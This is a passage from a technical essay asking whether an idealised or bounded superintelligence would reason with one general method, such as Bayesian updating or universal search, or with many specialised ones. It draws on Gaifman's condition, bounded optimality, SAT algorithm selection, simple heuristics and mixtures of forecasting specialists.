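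His other, harder example concerns "snarks", creatures that sometimes turn out to be "boojums". A reasoner might have 0.8 credence in the statement "any snark has a probability of 0.4 of being a boojum". Chapman asks what the reasoner should expect in the remaining 0.2 of cases, and whether a true value of 0.400001 would make the statement false. Bayesians usually treat the rate of boojums among snarks as unknown and spread their credence over its possible values. If the reasoner has 0.8 credence that the rate is 0.4 and 0.2 credence that it is 0.9, its credence that the next snark is a boojum is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. This works for the example, but Chapman wants a general system in which probabilities and quantifiers can be nested freely. He acknowledges that logicians have built restricted systems, but doesn't think a general one is achievable.

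### Probabilities for general statements

Haim Gaifman had already shown in 1964 how to assign probabilities to statements with quantifiers. His condition treats a general statement as the limit of longer and longer lists of its instances. If B(n) means that raven number n is black, then

P(all ravens are black) = limit of P(B(1) and B(2) and … and B(n)) as n grows

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) extended this to higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and functions and can express ordinary mathematics. They added a condition, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, that the prior must give positive credence to every statement that is true in at least one suitable possible world. A suitable world is roughly one in which the language can name a counterexample to every false generalisation.

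They proved that a reasoner needs exactly these two conditions to learn general truths. If a prior meets both, the credence in any general statement that could be true in a suitable world approaches 1 as the reasoner observes more and more of its instances without an exception. If the prior violates either condition, the credence in at least one such statement does not approach 1 under the same observations.

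Carnap's methods with λ above zero violate the second condition. With λ = 2, a reasoner that has seen n black ravens and no others has a credence of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m ravens will all be black. After 1,000 black ravens, it is 99.9% confident that the next one will be black, but its credence that the next million will all be black is only about 0.001. This credence approaches zero as m grows, so however many black ravens the reasoner has seen, it is certain that a raven of another colour will appear in an endless series. With an infinite λ, it doesn't even become confident that the next raven will be black.

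To avoid this, the reasoner must give some credence to the general statement at the start. Suppose it gives 0.1 to "all ravens are black" and divides the other 0.9 as if a fair coin decided the colour of each raven. After ten black ravens, its credence in the general statement is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024), or about 0.99.

Hutter and colleagues show that a single prior can do this for every eligible statement. One can list the eligible statements, choose for each one a suitable world in which it is true, and give these worlds weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The credence in any statement is then the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true. This is a good answer to Chapman's claim that probability can't handle quantifiers even with unlimited computation.

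It doesn't answer Norton, because the choice of worlds and weights is arbitrary, and a particular problem may need a different prior. Hutter and colleagues found this with the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, the contestant picks a door, and the host opens another with no prize behind it. The contestant does better to switch, but to derive this the researchers had to require a prior that treats the doors alike. The statement "the prize is behind the first door" then starts with probability 1/3, instead of the 1/2 that their construction usually gives a new statement.

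The Gaifman condition is also an assumption about the world. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that the condition follows if the reasoner's language has a name for every object. If some ravens might have no name, even an endless list of black ravens could leave one out.

The Gaifman condition makes a reasoner's credences impossible to compute in general. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows why. Nobody has proved it. If it is true, simple arithmetic confirms each instance, so a reasoner certain of the axioms of arithmetic has credence 1 in every finite list of instances. The Gaifman condition then requires credence 1 in the whole conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the credence must be 0. Anyone who could calculate this credence even roughly would therefore know whether the conjecture is true. A general procedure for calculating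 such credences would solve the halting problem, as would one for calculating Solomonoff's predictions.

Hutter and colleagues accept this limitation. They call their example of a reasoning agent "fictitious" because many of its operations are incomputable, and they describe finding practical approximations as an open problem. Even an ordinary computer with unlimited speed wouldn't be enough, because the reasoner would have to check infinitely many cases before answering. Gaifman's condition can therefore be part of a standard for judging credences, but no machine could use it as a method.

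### Where hypotheses come from

In another essay on Meaningness, about how to think well, Chapman argues that Bayesian methods leave out most of the work. Before anyone can update, they have to specify the hypotheses and decide what counts as evidence. His example is someone looking for the cause of manic depression who resolves to consider every hypothesis. These would include, for each grain of sand in the universe, the hypothesis that this grain alone causes the illness. Nobody tests or even thinks of such hypotheses, because people already know that sand is irrelevant.

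A reasoner with unlimited computing power could include the sand, giving each grain a tiny share of its credence and using the evidence to eliminate them. The example is therefore mainly about limited computing power, but Chapman also makes a point about vocabulary that doesn't depend on that limit. An explanation of manic depression in terms of emotions alone will probably fail, because "sadness" may cover several different conditions. If every hypothesis on the list uses that word, updating won't separate the conditions.

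Solomonoff induction avoids this problem when the source of the data is computable, because its list contains every computable hypothesis in every vocabulary. An unbounded reasoner therefore wouldn't need a separate ability to invent computable hypotheses.

Chapman's example of rationality without probability is less relevant here. A robot that can move only one block at a time has to stack a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one. If it moves the red block first, it gets stuck. Chapman proved that his planning algorithm, which uses logic and no probabilities, always solves such problems. But like the delivery route, the problem involves no uncertain facts. It shows that a reasoner needs more than induction, which a Bayesian can accept, but not that induction has more than one form.

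### Models that are nearly true

In 2024 Ngo raised a problem that adding more hypotheses might not solve. Bayesians assign credences to propositions that they treat as either true or false, but Ngo thinks many useful claims are somewhere in between. For example, a shop described as 500 metres away is probably about that far away, but not exactly. In another example, which he takes from Chapman, someone looking for water asks whether there is any in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant.

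Ngo would rather evaluate whole models, meaning structures that describe some aspect of reality. A weather model, for instance, has variables for temperature and pressure and a procedure for updating them. One model can be closer to the truth than another even if neither is exactly true. Physicists don't expect general relativity to be exactly right, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics, but Ngo thinks it would be absurd to call it simply false. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth, and Aristotle's is further still.

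The shape of the Earth shows why this is a problem for credences. The Earth's radius is about 6,378 kilometres at the equator and 6,357 at the poles, so it isn't exactly a sphere. It isn't a flat disc either. A reasoner that knows both facts gives each hypothesis a credence of zero, so its credences don't reflect how much better the sphere is as a description.

Ngo limits Bayesianism to the special case of choosing from a finished list that contains the exact truth. He thinks most scientific work consists of building the models that would go on such a list. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, each of which halves the space of possibilities. Ngo says that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed even one bit about how to unify general relativity with quantum mechanics, physicists would have finished the task many times over. A hundred independent bits would be enough to pick one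 theory from a list of about 10³⁰, but physicists have no such list, and they can't use evidence to select a theory that nobody has listed.

Several commenters thought that a Bayesian could handle approximation without degrees of truth. One pointed out that the error in "500 metres away" is a distance, so a reasoner can include it in the claim. For example, it is exactly true that every point on the Earth's surface is within 25 kilometres of a certain sphere, whereas a flat disc would need a margin of thousands of kilometres. Another commenter suggested something similar for theories, adding just enough random noise to a model's predictions to fit the data. Newton's mechanics would need more noise for very fast objects, and a truer model would need less overall.

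These proposals work well once someone has decided which predictions matter. A model's average error can vary greatly with the test cases, as Ngo notes about machine learning. A sphere is an excellent model of the Earth for an astronomer but useless for choosing a ski slope, so no single number for how close the model is to the truth will suit everyone.

The commenter who discussed the shop also responded to the problem of vague words. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Ngo asks whether this includes a future in which people have uploaded their minds to computers or frozen themselves for later revival. The friend may never have thought about these cases, so there may be no fact about what he meant. The commenter replied that a Bayesian can treat the meaning of the sentence as an unobserved variable and remain uncertain about it even after learning every physical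 fact. He compared this variable to temperature in a simple model of a gas, where the temperature determines how widely the particles' speeds vary. Someone who knew the speed of every particle could estimate the temperature very precisely but would still be slightly uncertain about it.

Ngo was not persuaded, and wrote in a later review of his own essay that vagueness and uncertainty differ because only uncertainty obeys the laws of probability. Suppose a reasoner expresses the vagueness of "the Earth is a sphere" as a credence of at least 0.8. Every point on a sphere is equally far from its centre, so coherence requires a credence of at least 0.8 that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre. That claim is obviously false, because the Earth has mountains.

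A Bayesian can avoid this result by using the same meaning of "sphere" throughout. If it means "roughly a sphere", it follows only that all the points are at roughly the same distance, which is true, and if it means an exact sphere, both statements are false. But Ngo is right that the laws of probability don't determine which meaning to use. He now describes vagueness as a question of which language to use, and uncertainty as something that arises within a language. Even the commenter agreed that Bayesianism offers almost no guidance on how to solve such problems, though he thought it didn't prevent anyone from solving them.

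In his review, Ngo also regretted that the essay had opened with degrees of truth, because he considers most formal theories of them useless. His main point was about models, and he had thought logical induction was the most promising starting point for a formal account of how to score them.

Another commenter defended degrees of truth for a different reason. A reasoner that can discuss the truth of its own beliefs can form the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. If truth values range from 0 to 1, and the negation of a sentence with value v has the value 1 − v, the sentence can consistently have the value 1/2. But the reasoner then can't have any way of saying that a sentence is exactly true, since that would bring the paradoxes back. This would apply to a superintelligence however fast it could compute. The commenter still expected such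 a theory to look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes.

### Bayes within a model but not between models

The statistician Andrew Gelman follows a practice much like the one Ngo recommends. He uses Bayesian updating to express his uncertainty about the quantities inside a model, but not to decide how probable the model is. He works mostly in social science and public health, where he assumes that every model is false. He builds a model, compares its predictions with the data, and improves it where the fit is poor.

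He prefers to say that Newton's laws fitted the evidence well in 1850, and that physicists later found where they didn't fit. He doesn't find it useful to say that the probability of the laws was 99% in 1850, 50% in 1900 and 0.01% by 1920. When he has two rival models, he prefers to build a third that includes both as special cases. To decide whether a factor matters, for example, he would include it in the model and estimate the size of its effect, instead of calculating the probability that the effect is exactly zero.

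One of his reasons is that comparisons between models can depend heavily on parts of the prior that no data can test. Suppose an effect is estimated at 2.5, with a standard error of 1. In one model, the effect is zero. In the other, it has a bell-curve prior centred on zero. If the standard deviation of this prior is 10, the data are about 2.2 times as likely under the second model. If it is 100, they are about 4.4 times as likely under the first. But the second model's best estimate of the effect barely changes, from 2.48 to 2.50. More computing power wouldn't help, because both calculations are already exact.

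Gelman doesn't claim that everyone should work as he does. He praises other statisticians who average over several models, and suggests that different methods suit different subjects. A student who read his remarks asked why it is useful to calculate uncertainty inside a model that is certainly false, since the result will understate the real uncertainty. Gelman had already admitted to another reader that he can't unconditionally accept conclusions drawn within a model he rejects. He thought the justification must depend on some kind of robustness in the models he uses, but said he had no great answer.

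The economist Robin Hanson, whose account of ideal belief had prompted Gelman's remarks, suggested treating a false model as a stand-in for a range of possibly correct models near it. He also thought that any claim that might be true should have a probability. This is reasonable for predictions, which can be exactly right even if no model is. For example, before astronomers measured Mercury's orbit precisely, they could have given a probability to the claim that the orbit would agree with Newton's laws.

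But Gelman's checks can show that every model on a fixed list fits badly, which updating on that list can't do. Updating still raises credence in the least bad model, as when a reasoner has to call a fair coin either heads-heavy or tails-heavy. A Bayesian can add "none of these" to the list, but to update on that option, it needs to know how probable the data would be if none of the models were true. It can't calculate this without a further hypothesis about what is true instead.

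## Why limited computation favours specialised methods

Most of the objections from Norton, Chapman and Ngo apply even to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A physical superintelligence also has to finish computing in time, whether it is planning the van's route or forecasting tomorrow's rain.

### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, as if thinking took no time. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the example of chess, where a program that searched exhaustively for perfect moves might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose when its clock ran out. One could instead require the program to choose its calculations well, but working out which ones are worth doing also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

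Russell and Subramanian therefore evaluate whole programs instead of single moves or calculations. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run does better, on average, at the tasks it will face:

bounded-optimal program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here E is the set of possible environments, weighted by their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in them. The number of different programs that fit in 8 megabytes of memory is 2 to the power of about 67 million. That number is finite, so at least one of the programs must have the best expected results in tournament chess. Nobody knows which one it is, but a computer with that much memory could run it, whereas it couldn't run the perfectly rational player.

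Bounded optimality ranks programs without specifying how to find the best one. The best program might use one method or many. Russell and Subramanian prove that one is sometimes enough. Their example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. It can run several procedures in turn, each with a known running time and a known average quality, and it acts on the best answer it has when time runs out. If the machine knows the deadline, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest average quality among those that finish in time. A single procedure is also best if each second of computation reduces the value of the result by the same amount.

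An uncertain deadline can change this. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and gives an answer of quality 0.5, a careful one takes 5 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.9, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. An unfinished answer counts as 0. The quick procedure finishes in time in 90% of cases, so its average quality is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The careful one finishes in 50% of cases, so its average is also 0.45. If the machine runs the quick procedure first and then the careful one, it finishes only the quick one in 50% of cases and both in 40%, so the average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61.

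So a shortage of time doesn't always favour several methods. But this model gives each procedure one average quality for all letters, so it leaves out the possibility that one reads print better and another handwriting. Such differences provide most of the case for specialised methods.

### Universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described an algorithm that is, in a certain sense, as fast as every specialised algorithm for problems whose solutions are easy to check. For instance, it may be hard to find two whole numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number, but multiplying a proposed pair quickly shows whether it is right.

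Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how the search works. It runs all possible programs in parallel and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the computing time. Solomonoff induction uses the same numbers as weights for hypotheses. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first answer that passes. For every program p that solves the problem,

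time for universal search ≤ 2^ℓ(p) × (time for p to run + time to check its answer)

A machine can do this one step at a time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that works in rounds, doubling the time budget each time. In a round with a budget of 1,024 steps, a two-bit program runs for up to 256 steps and a ten-bit program for one step.

The factor 2^ℓ(p) doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If the best program takes four times as long whenever the problem doubles in size, the limit on universal search's running time grows at the same rate, as long as checking is no slower. By growth rate alone, no program for these problems beats universal search.

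In practice the factor is enormous. A 100-bit program is about as long as twelve characters of text, and universal search spends one step in every 1.3 × 10³⁰ on it. A machine that runs a billion steps a second could take about 40 trillion years to reach the program's first step. If the shortest good solver fills a megabyte, the factor has about 2.4 million digits.

Hutter reduced the factor to 5. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the case at hand, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. But the time it needs to find a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. Hutter calls his bounds on the fixed overheads "tremendous", and for a proof of 1,000 bits the overhead is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

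Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, acknowledges that his notion of optimality ignores constant factors completely. He concludes from people's success at such tasks that they must have built-in guessing algorithms that are efficient and "quite universal". This supports the idea of a practical general method. But people could also have succeeded by using many narrower ways of guessing, each suited to some kinds of problem.

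Universal search is slow because it uses no knowledge of the problem. Even when it is looking for the factors of a number, it runs every short program, including those that sort lists or print zeros. A search that skips irrelevant programs is faster, but it may skip the right one. *The program is still there* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a system that looks for programs to generate a given sequence. The system works out part of each program directly, without testing candidates, which avoids an exponential amount of computation "only by giving up coverage".

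### Running several algorithms or choosing one

A reasoner can apply the idea behind universal search to a short list of good algorithms. Suppose solver A takes 1 second on half of all problems and 1,000 seconds on the rest, and solver B does the reverse. Either solver alone takes an average of 500.5 seconds. If a computer switches rapidly between them and stops when one finishes, every problem takes about 2 seconds. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a real choice between two standard ways of exploring a tree of possibilities. Choosing the wrong one can slow a search by a factor of 10,000 or more, whereas running both takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone.

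This works only if the solvers are slow on different problems and there are few of them. If they were slow on the same problems, running both would only double the time. With 1,000 solvers, each fast on a different thousandth of the problems, a computer running them all would need about 1,000 seconds per problem, which is as long as the wrong solver takes. Universal search has the same difficulty on a much larger scale because it runs every possible program.

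With so many solvers, it is better to look at the problem first and predict which one will be fast. Suppose this takes 0.1 seconds and the prediction is right 99% of the time. The average time is then 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 seconds. That is much less than 1,000 seconds, though with only two solvers, running both would be faster. In 1976 John Rice named this choice the algorithm selection problem.

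The best-studied example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula consists of yes-or-no variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and a solver has to find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. Engineers translate many other problems into this form, including scheduling and checking circuits for errors. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that no solver is best on all formulas. A solver that does best on average may be far slower than other solvers on particular formulas.

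To build SATzilla, Xu and colleagues ran existing solvers on many sample formulas and recorded their running times. They also measured features of each formula that are quick to compute and, for each solver, fitted a regression that predicts the logarithm of its running time from those features. Given a new formula, SATzilla first runs two solvers briefly in case the formula is easy. It then measures the features and runs the solver with the lowest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next best. In the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants, versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze.

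Removing a solver that SATzilla often chose wrongly could improve the whole system, because its predictions are imperfect. A superintelligence with many methods would have the same problem unless it could predict perfectly which one to use, and Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can determine exactly how long an arbitrary SAT algorithm will take without running it.

### A separate solver for each kind of problem

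SATzilla chose between solvers that people had already written. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, write new ones from scratch. They used 189 families of formulas, each from one source, such as a particular kind of puzzle or a program that checks software. The AI wrote a solver for each family, using 80% of the formulas for practice, and the researchers tested the solver on the remaining 20%.

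On 64% of the families, the new solver was at least as fast as the best of four solvers that had won past competitions. The geometric mean speed-up over that solver was fivefold, including the time to check the answers. On 14% of the families, the new solver was at least 100 times faster. On average, each new solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. Green and colleagues also report that they combined more than 100 early versions into a general solver, which won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

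Many of the specialists are faster because they identify the original problem that the formula encodes. In one family of formulas, the problem is whether a certain number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. The specialist for this family counts the rooks and the rows, and if there are more rooks than rows, that proves no arrangement works. A general solver has only a long list of constraints on yes-or-no variables to work from.

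For another example, suppose there are three switches, and exactly one of each pair must be on. If we count the switches that are on in each pair and add the counts, the total should be three. But the total counts every switch twice, so it must be even, and the requirements contradict each other. Gaussian elimination uses this kind of arithmetic, and the time it needs to solve such problems grows as a power of their size. Most modern SAT solvers instead guess values, and when a guess leads to a contradiction, they add a constraint that rules it out. On some of these problems, their proofs that no solution exists have to be exponentially long. Yet Gaussian elimination can't replace them, because it works only on linear equations.

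This is good evidence that specialists can be much faster, though they did worse than the best existing solver on 36% of the families. SAT is also an especially favourable case. Green and colleagues say their approach requires problems of different kinds, a measurable goal such as speed, and answers that are easy to check. When answers are checked, a badly written specialist wastes time, but its wrong answers are caught. The superintelligence can check a proof of its conjecture in this way, but not a forecast of the climate in a century.

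General solvers are still improving too. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) used AI to develop general SAT solvers on problems from the 2024 competition, and reports that these solvers beat the best human-engineered entrants on the 2025 problems. But Green and colleagues note that choosing the fastest available solver for each formula would have beaten the winner of every competition so far.

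A specialised solver is worth building only if the reasoner will use it enough. Suppose a general solver takes 10 seconds on each formula in a family and a specialised one takes 2. If the specialised solver takes an hour and a half to write, the reasoner must use it on more than 675 formulas to save time overall. For a problem that will come up only once, the general solver is better.

### Simple rules that people use

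People also seem to use many specialised methods. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls this collection the adaptive toolbox. Its tools are heuristics, and *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) defines these as efficient processes that ignore some of the available information. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The fielder reaches the right place without estimating the ball's speed, its spin or the wind.

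A heuristic called take-the-best judges which of two things has more of some quality, such as which of two German cities is larger. It checks cues one at a time, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league or hosts major exhibitions, starting with the cue that has most often been right. It stops at the first cue that differs between the cities, chooses the city which that cue favours, and ignores the rest. Another heuristic, called tallying or Dawes's rule, counts the cues in favour of each city and treats them all as equally important.

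Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these heuristics with multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for each cue from the data. They used 20 data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages in *Simple heuristics*.

| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data used to fit it | Correct on new data |
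|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order, stopping at the first that differs | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the original data best but predicted new data less accurately than both take-the-best and tallying. It overfitted, because a flexible method adjusts its weights to accidents of the sample that don't recur. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that using a heuristic doesn't always mean giving up accuracy to save effort, because ignoring information can improve accuracy even when computation is unlimited.

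The differences are small, and Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* notes that under some specifications take-the-best only equalled regression. The amount of data also matters. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, on house prices, and found that take-the-best was more accurate than regression with 20 training examples but less accurate with 100. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared methods on 60 data sets and found that simple models, such as one with equal weights, routinely did better than state-of-the-art regression.

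This is therefore an argument from limited data more than from limited computation, since any laptop can run a regression on eight cues. Todd and Gigerenzer contrast human reasoners with the superintelligence that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, which would never overfit because it would have no uncertain predictions to make. A physical superintelligence would have to make uncertain predictions from limited data, so it could overfit too, but it might not need take-the-best to prevent this.

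### Heuristics as Bayesian inference with strong priors

Parpart and colleagues argue that both heuristics are extreme cases of Bayesian inference. Their first model predicts the better of two options from a weighted sum of cues. It assumes the reasoner knows which way each cue points, so no weight can be negative. The prior for each weight is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, and a single number, η, sets its width.

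If η is very large, the prior hardly restricts the weights, and the model behaves like regression. As η shrinks towards zero, the weights shrink too, and the data have less influence on them. In the limit, every weight has the same average, about 0.8η. Halving every weight doesn't change which option has the larger total, so only the ratios between the weights matter. These ratios are now all 1, so the model just counts cues, which is tallying.

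Parpart and colleagues use a second model to get take-the-best. Its prior reduces the influence of correlations between cues, and an infinitely strong prior removes that influence entirely, as in take-the-best. The decision then follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal. If each cue gets one vote instead, the same prior produces tallying. So the prior explains why both heuristics ignore correlations, but the difference between them comes from a decision rule that the researchers add separately.

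They tested both models on the same 20 data sets, and a prior of intermediate strength did better than the heuristic on every one. A reasoner with such a prior uses all the information but doesn't trust a small sample too much. The researchers conclude that heuristics work because they make assumptions that roughly fit the world, and that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best way to apply those assumptions.

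This account led to better methods than either regression or the heuristics, so it does more than redescribe the heuristics in Bayesian terms. It also weakens the case for a toolbox, since one family of models with an adjustable prior could replace several separate rules. But the reasoner would still need specialised knowledge of how strong to make the prior for each kind of problem.

Parpart and colleagues don't consider computation in their proof. They leave open whether the brain can run the intermediate models or uses heuristics because those models are intractable. A superintelligence could easily run the models for eight cues, and it should probably prefer them to take-the-best. But the proof doesn't help when the full Bayesian calculation would take longer than the time available. The reasoner then has to choose between approximations, and different ones may suit different problems.

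### The cost of choosing a strategy

A reasoner with many strategies has to spend time choosing between them. It could calculate how best to choose, but then it would have to decide how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. Todd and Gigerenzer raise a related problem, that a mind would need an unworkable number of heuristics if every slightly different situation needed its own. They think heuristics avoid this because they are simple enough to work in a range of similar situations.

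Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people choose between decision strategies. *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* describes older models in which people already know each strategy's advantages and drawbacks and deliberately weigh them. In a later theory by Rieskamp and Otto, people learn which strategies to expect good results from by trying them. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths study such choices as rational metareasoning, or deciding how to think. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, which comes from this line of research, treats a whole strategy as if it were one elementary step of thought. The mind can then compare "plan the whole trip" with "follow the usual habit" directly, without weighing every calculation that planning would involve.

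Experiments suggest that people choose fairly sensibly. According to *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, they tend to concentrate on a few attributes when a few are enough. This doesn't show that they find the best strategy. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* points out that searching for optimal strategies itself takes so much computation that a founder of rational metareasoning eventually gave up the approach.

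A reasoner can choose a method quickly if it has done most of the computation in advance. Xu and colleagues used a great deal of computing time to learn which solver suits which formula, so SATzilla needs only a quick calculation for each new formula. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022) uses machine learning to find good heuristics for different kinds of gamble before anyone has to choose. Bounded optimality allows for this preparation because it evaluates a program over all the tasks it will face, so a program that chooses quickly but imperfectly can do better than one that works out the ideal strategy each time.

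### Whether greater capability removes the advantage

For a fixed set of problems, faster machines make specialisation less useful. A machine a trillion times faster would reduce solver A's 1,000 seconds to a nanosecond, so there would be little reason to keep solver B. A superintelligence might therefore use one simple method for many tasks that now require several.

As with the van's route, extra speed does little for the hardest problems. A SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so each new variable doubles the work of checking them all. At a billion assignments a second, a machine can check every assignment of 46 variables in a day. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a machine a trillion times faster could manage only 86 variables. Yet Green and colleagues note that modern SAT solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables, because formulas from real problems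 have structure that the solvers exploit. For universal search, a trillionfold increase in speed offsets only 40 extra bits of program length, or five characters of text.

A good specialised method can gain a larger advantage as the machine gets faster, if the reasoner uses the speed to attempt larger problems. Suppose that on a problem with n variables, a general method takes 2ⁿ steps and a specialised one takes n³. The specialised method needs about 9 billion times fewer steps with 50 variables and about 1.7 billion trillion times fewer with 90.

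A more capable reasoner could also write specialised solvers faster. Green and colleagues argue that people have mostly relied on general software because building anything else was expensive. If a superintelligence could write a good solver in a second instead of an hour and a half, it would save time from the first formula onwards in the earlier example. The benefit of simple heuristics is less likely to last, because it depends on having few examples and would disappear wherever the superintelligence had plenty of data or a good enough prior.

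A superintelligence might also discover one efficient algorithm that solves every SAT formula. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, though most computer scientists think it is. Because SAT is NP-complete, such an algorithm would also give an efficient way to solve every problem in a large class, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. This would be the best case for a single method. But "efficient" means only that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A specialised method that solved one family of formulas 100 times faster would still be worth keeping.

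## When many methods combined count as one

A superintelligence with a thousand specialised methods might use a single rule to decide how much to rely on each, and it isn't obvious whether it would then have one method or a thousand. SATzilla's rule only had to pick a solver, because the answers were easy to check. A reasoner usually has to act on a forecast before anyone can check it, so it needs a rule for weighing methods that disagree.

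### Sixteen forecasters under one rule

Suppose the superintelligence has 16 ways of forecasting rain and doesn't know which is best. It gives each method a weight of 1/16 and takes the weighted average of their forecasts. After each day, it multiplies each method's weight by the probability the method gave to the actual weather, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. This is a Bayesian mixture, which is Bayesian updating with forecasting methods in place of hypotheses.

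The gambler who combined a billion advisers used the same rule and fell at most about 30 bits behind the best adviser. With 16 methods, the combination's log loss exceeds the best method's by at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, however long the sequence. Log loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

For example, suppose one method gives the actual weather a probability of 0.8 every day, and the other 15 always say 0.5.

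| Days | Weight on the best method | Its total loss (bits) | Mixture's total loss (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 4.33 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 3.22 | 7.03 | 3.82 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 6.44 | 10.44 | 4.00 |

After 20 days the mixture is almost identical to the best method, and its total extra loss is close to the 4-bit limit. The guarantee is only relative to the 16 methods, so if all are bad, the mixture can be bad too. The reasoner also has to run all 16 every day.

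### Other measures of loss

Many mistakes don't have a logarithmic cost. Suppose that each round the reasoner has to follow one of the 16 methods, and that every method's loss in a round is between 0 and 1. It can choose a method at random in proportion to the weights, then multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × loss). The number η, called the learning rate, controls how strongly the reasoner reacts to each result. Over T rounds with N methods,

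expected excess over the best method ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large if the reasoner moves away from equal weights too slowly, and the second is large if it reacts too strongly to luck. With 16 methods and 10,000 rounds, the choice of η greatly affects the guarantee.

| Learning rate η | Limit on the excess loss |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,774 |
| 0.047 | 118 |
| 1 | 1,253 |

The best setting is √(8 ln N / T), or about 0.047, which makes the two terms equal. At this setting, a method that has lost 100 more than another has less than a hundredth of the other's weight. The limit of 118 is about 0.012 per round. It grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds increases.

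No rule can reduce this to a fixed amount like the 4 bits. Suppose the rounds are tosses of a fair coin, each wrong guess counts as one error, and all 16 methods guess at random. The reasoner expects 5,000 errors in 10,000 tosses whatever rule it uses, but the luckiest of the 16 methods will make about 88 fewer on average. So no rule can guarantee an excess below about 88 errors.

Bayesian updating is the special case in which loss is the natural logarithm and η is 1. In general, the reasoner has to set η, and the best setting depends on the number of rounds. If it doesn't know that number, it can lower η as the rounds go by, which raises the limit to about 236.

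### Specialists that abstain

These guarantees compare the combination with the best single method over the whole sequence. That comparison is weak if one method predicts well when a weather front approaches and another does in dry spells. In 1997 Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire, Yoram Singer and Manfred Warmuth extended the guarantees to specialists, which are methods that may abstain on any round.

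Each day the reasoner averages only the forecasts of the specialists that make one. Suppose that as a front approaches, a specialist with a weight of 0.3 gives rain a probability of 0.9, another with a weight of 0.1 gives it 0.5, and the rest abstain. The combined forecast is

(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.8

If it rains, the reasoner multiplies the two weights by 0.9/0.8 and 0.5/0.8, so they become 0.3375 and 0.0625. They still sum to 0.4, and the weights of the specialists that abstained don't change.

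This works because the result is the same as if every abstaining specialist had repeated the combined forecast. The average would still be 0.8, and ordinary Bayesian updating would produce the same new weights, so the limit of 4 bits for 16 methods still applies. When a specialist abstains, its imagined loss equals the mixture's, so the mixture loses at most 4 bits more than that specialist over the days when it does forecast. If one specialist covers all days with a front and another covers all other days, the mixture loses at most 8 bits more than a reasoner that always used the specialist covering that day.

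So a reasoner can use Bayes' rule to combine methods that don't make predictions about everything. But a specialist isn't a hypothesis in the usual Bayesian sense, because it doesn't assign a probability to the whole sequence. The other specialists have to supply the missing predictions.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

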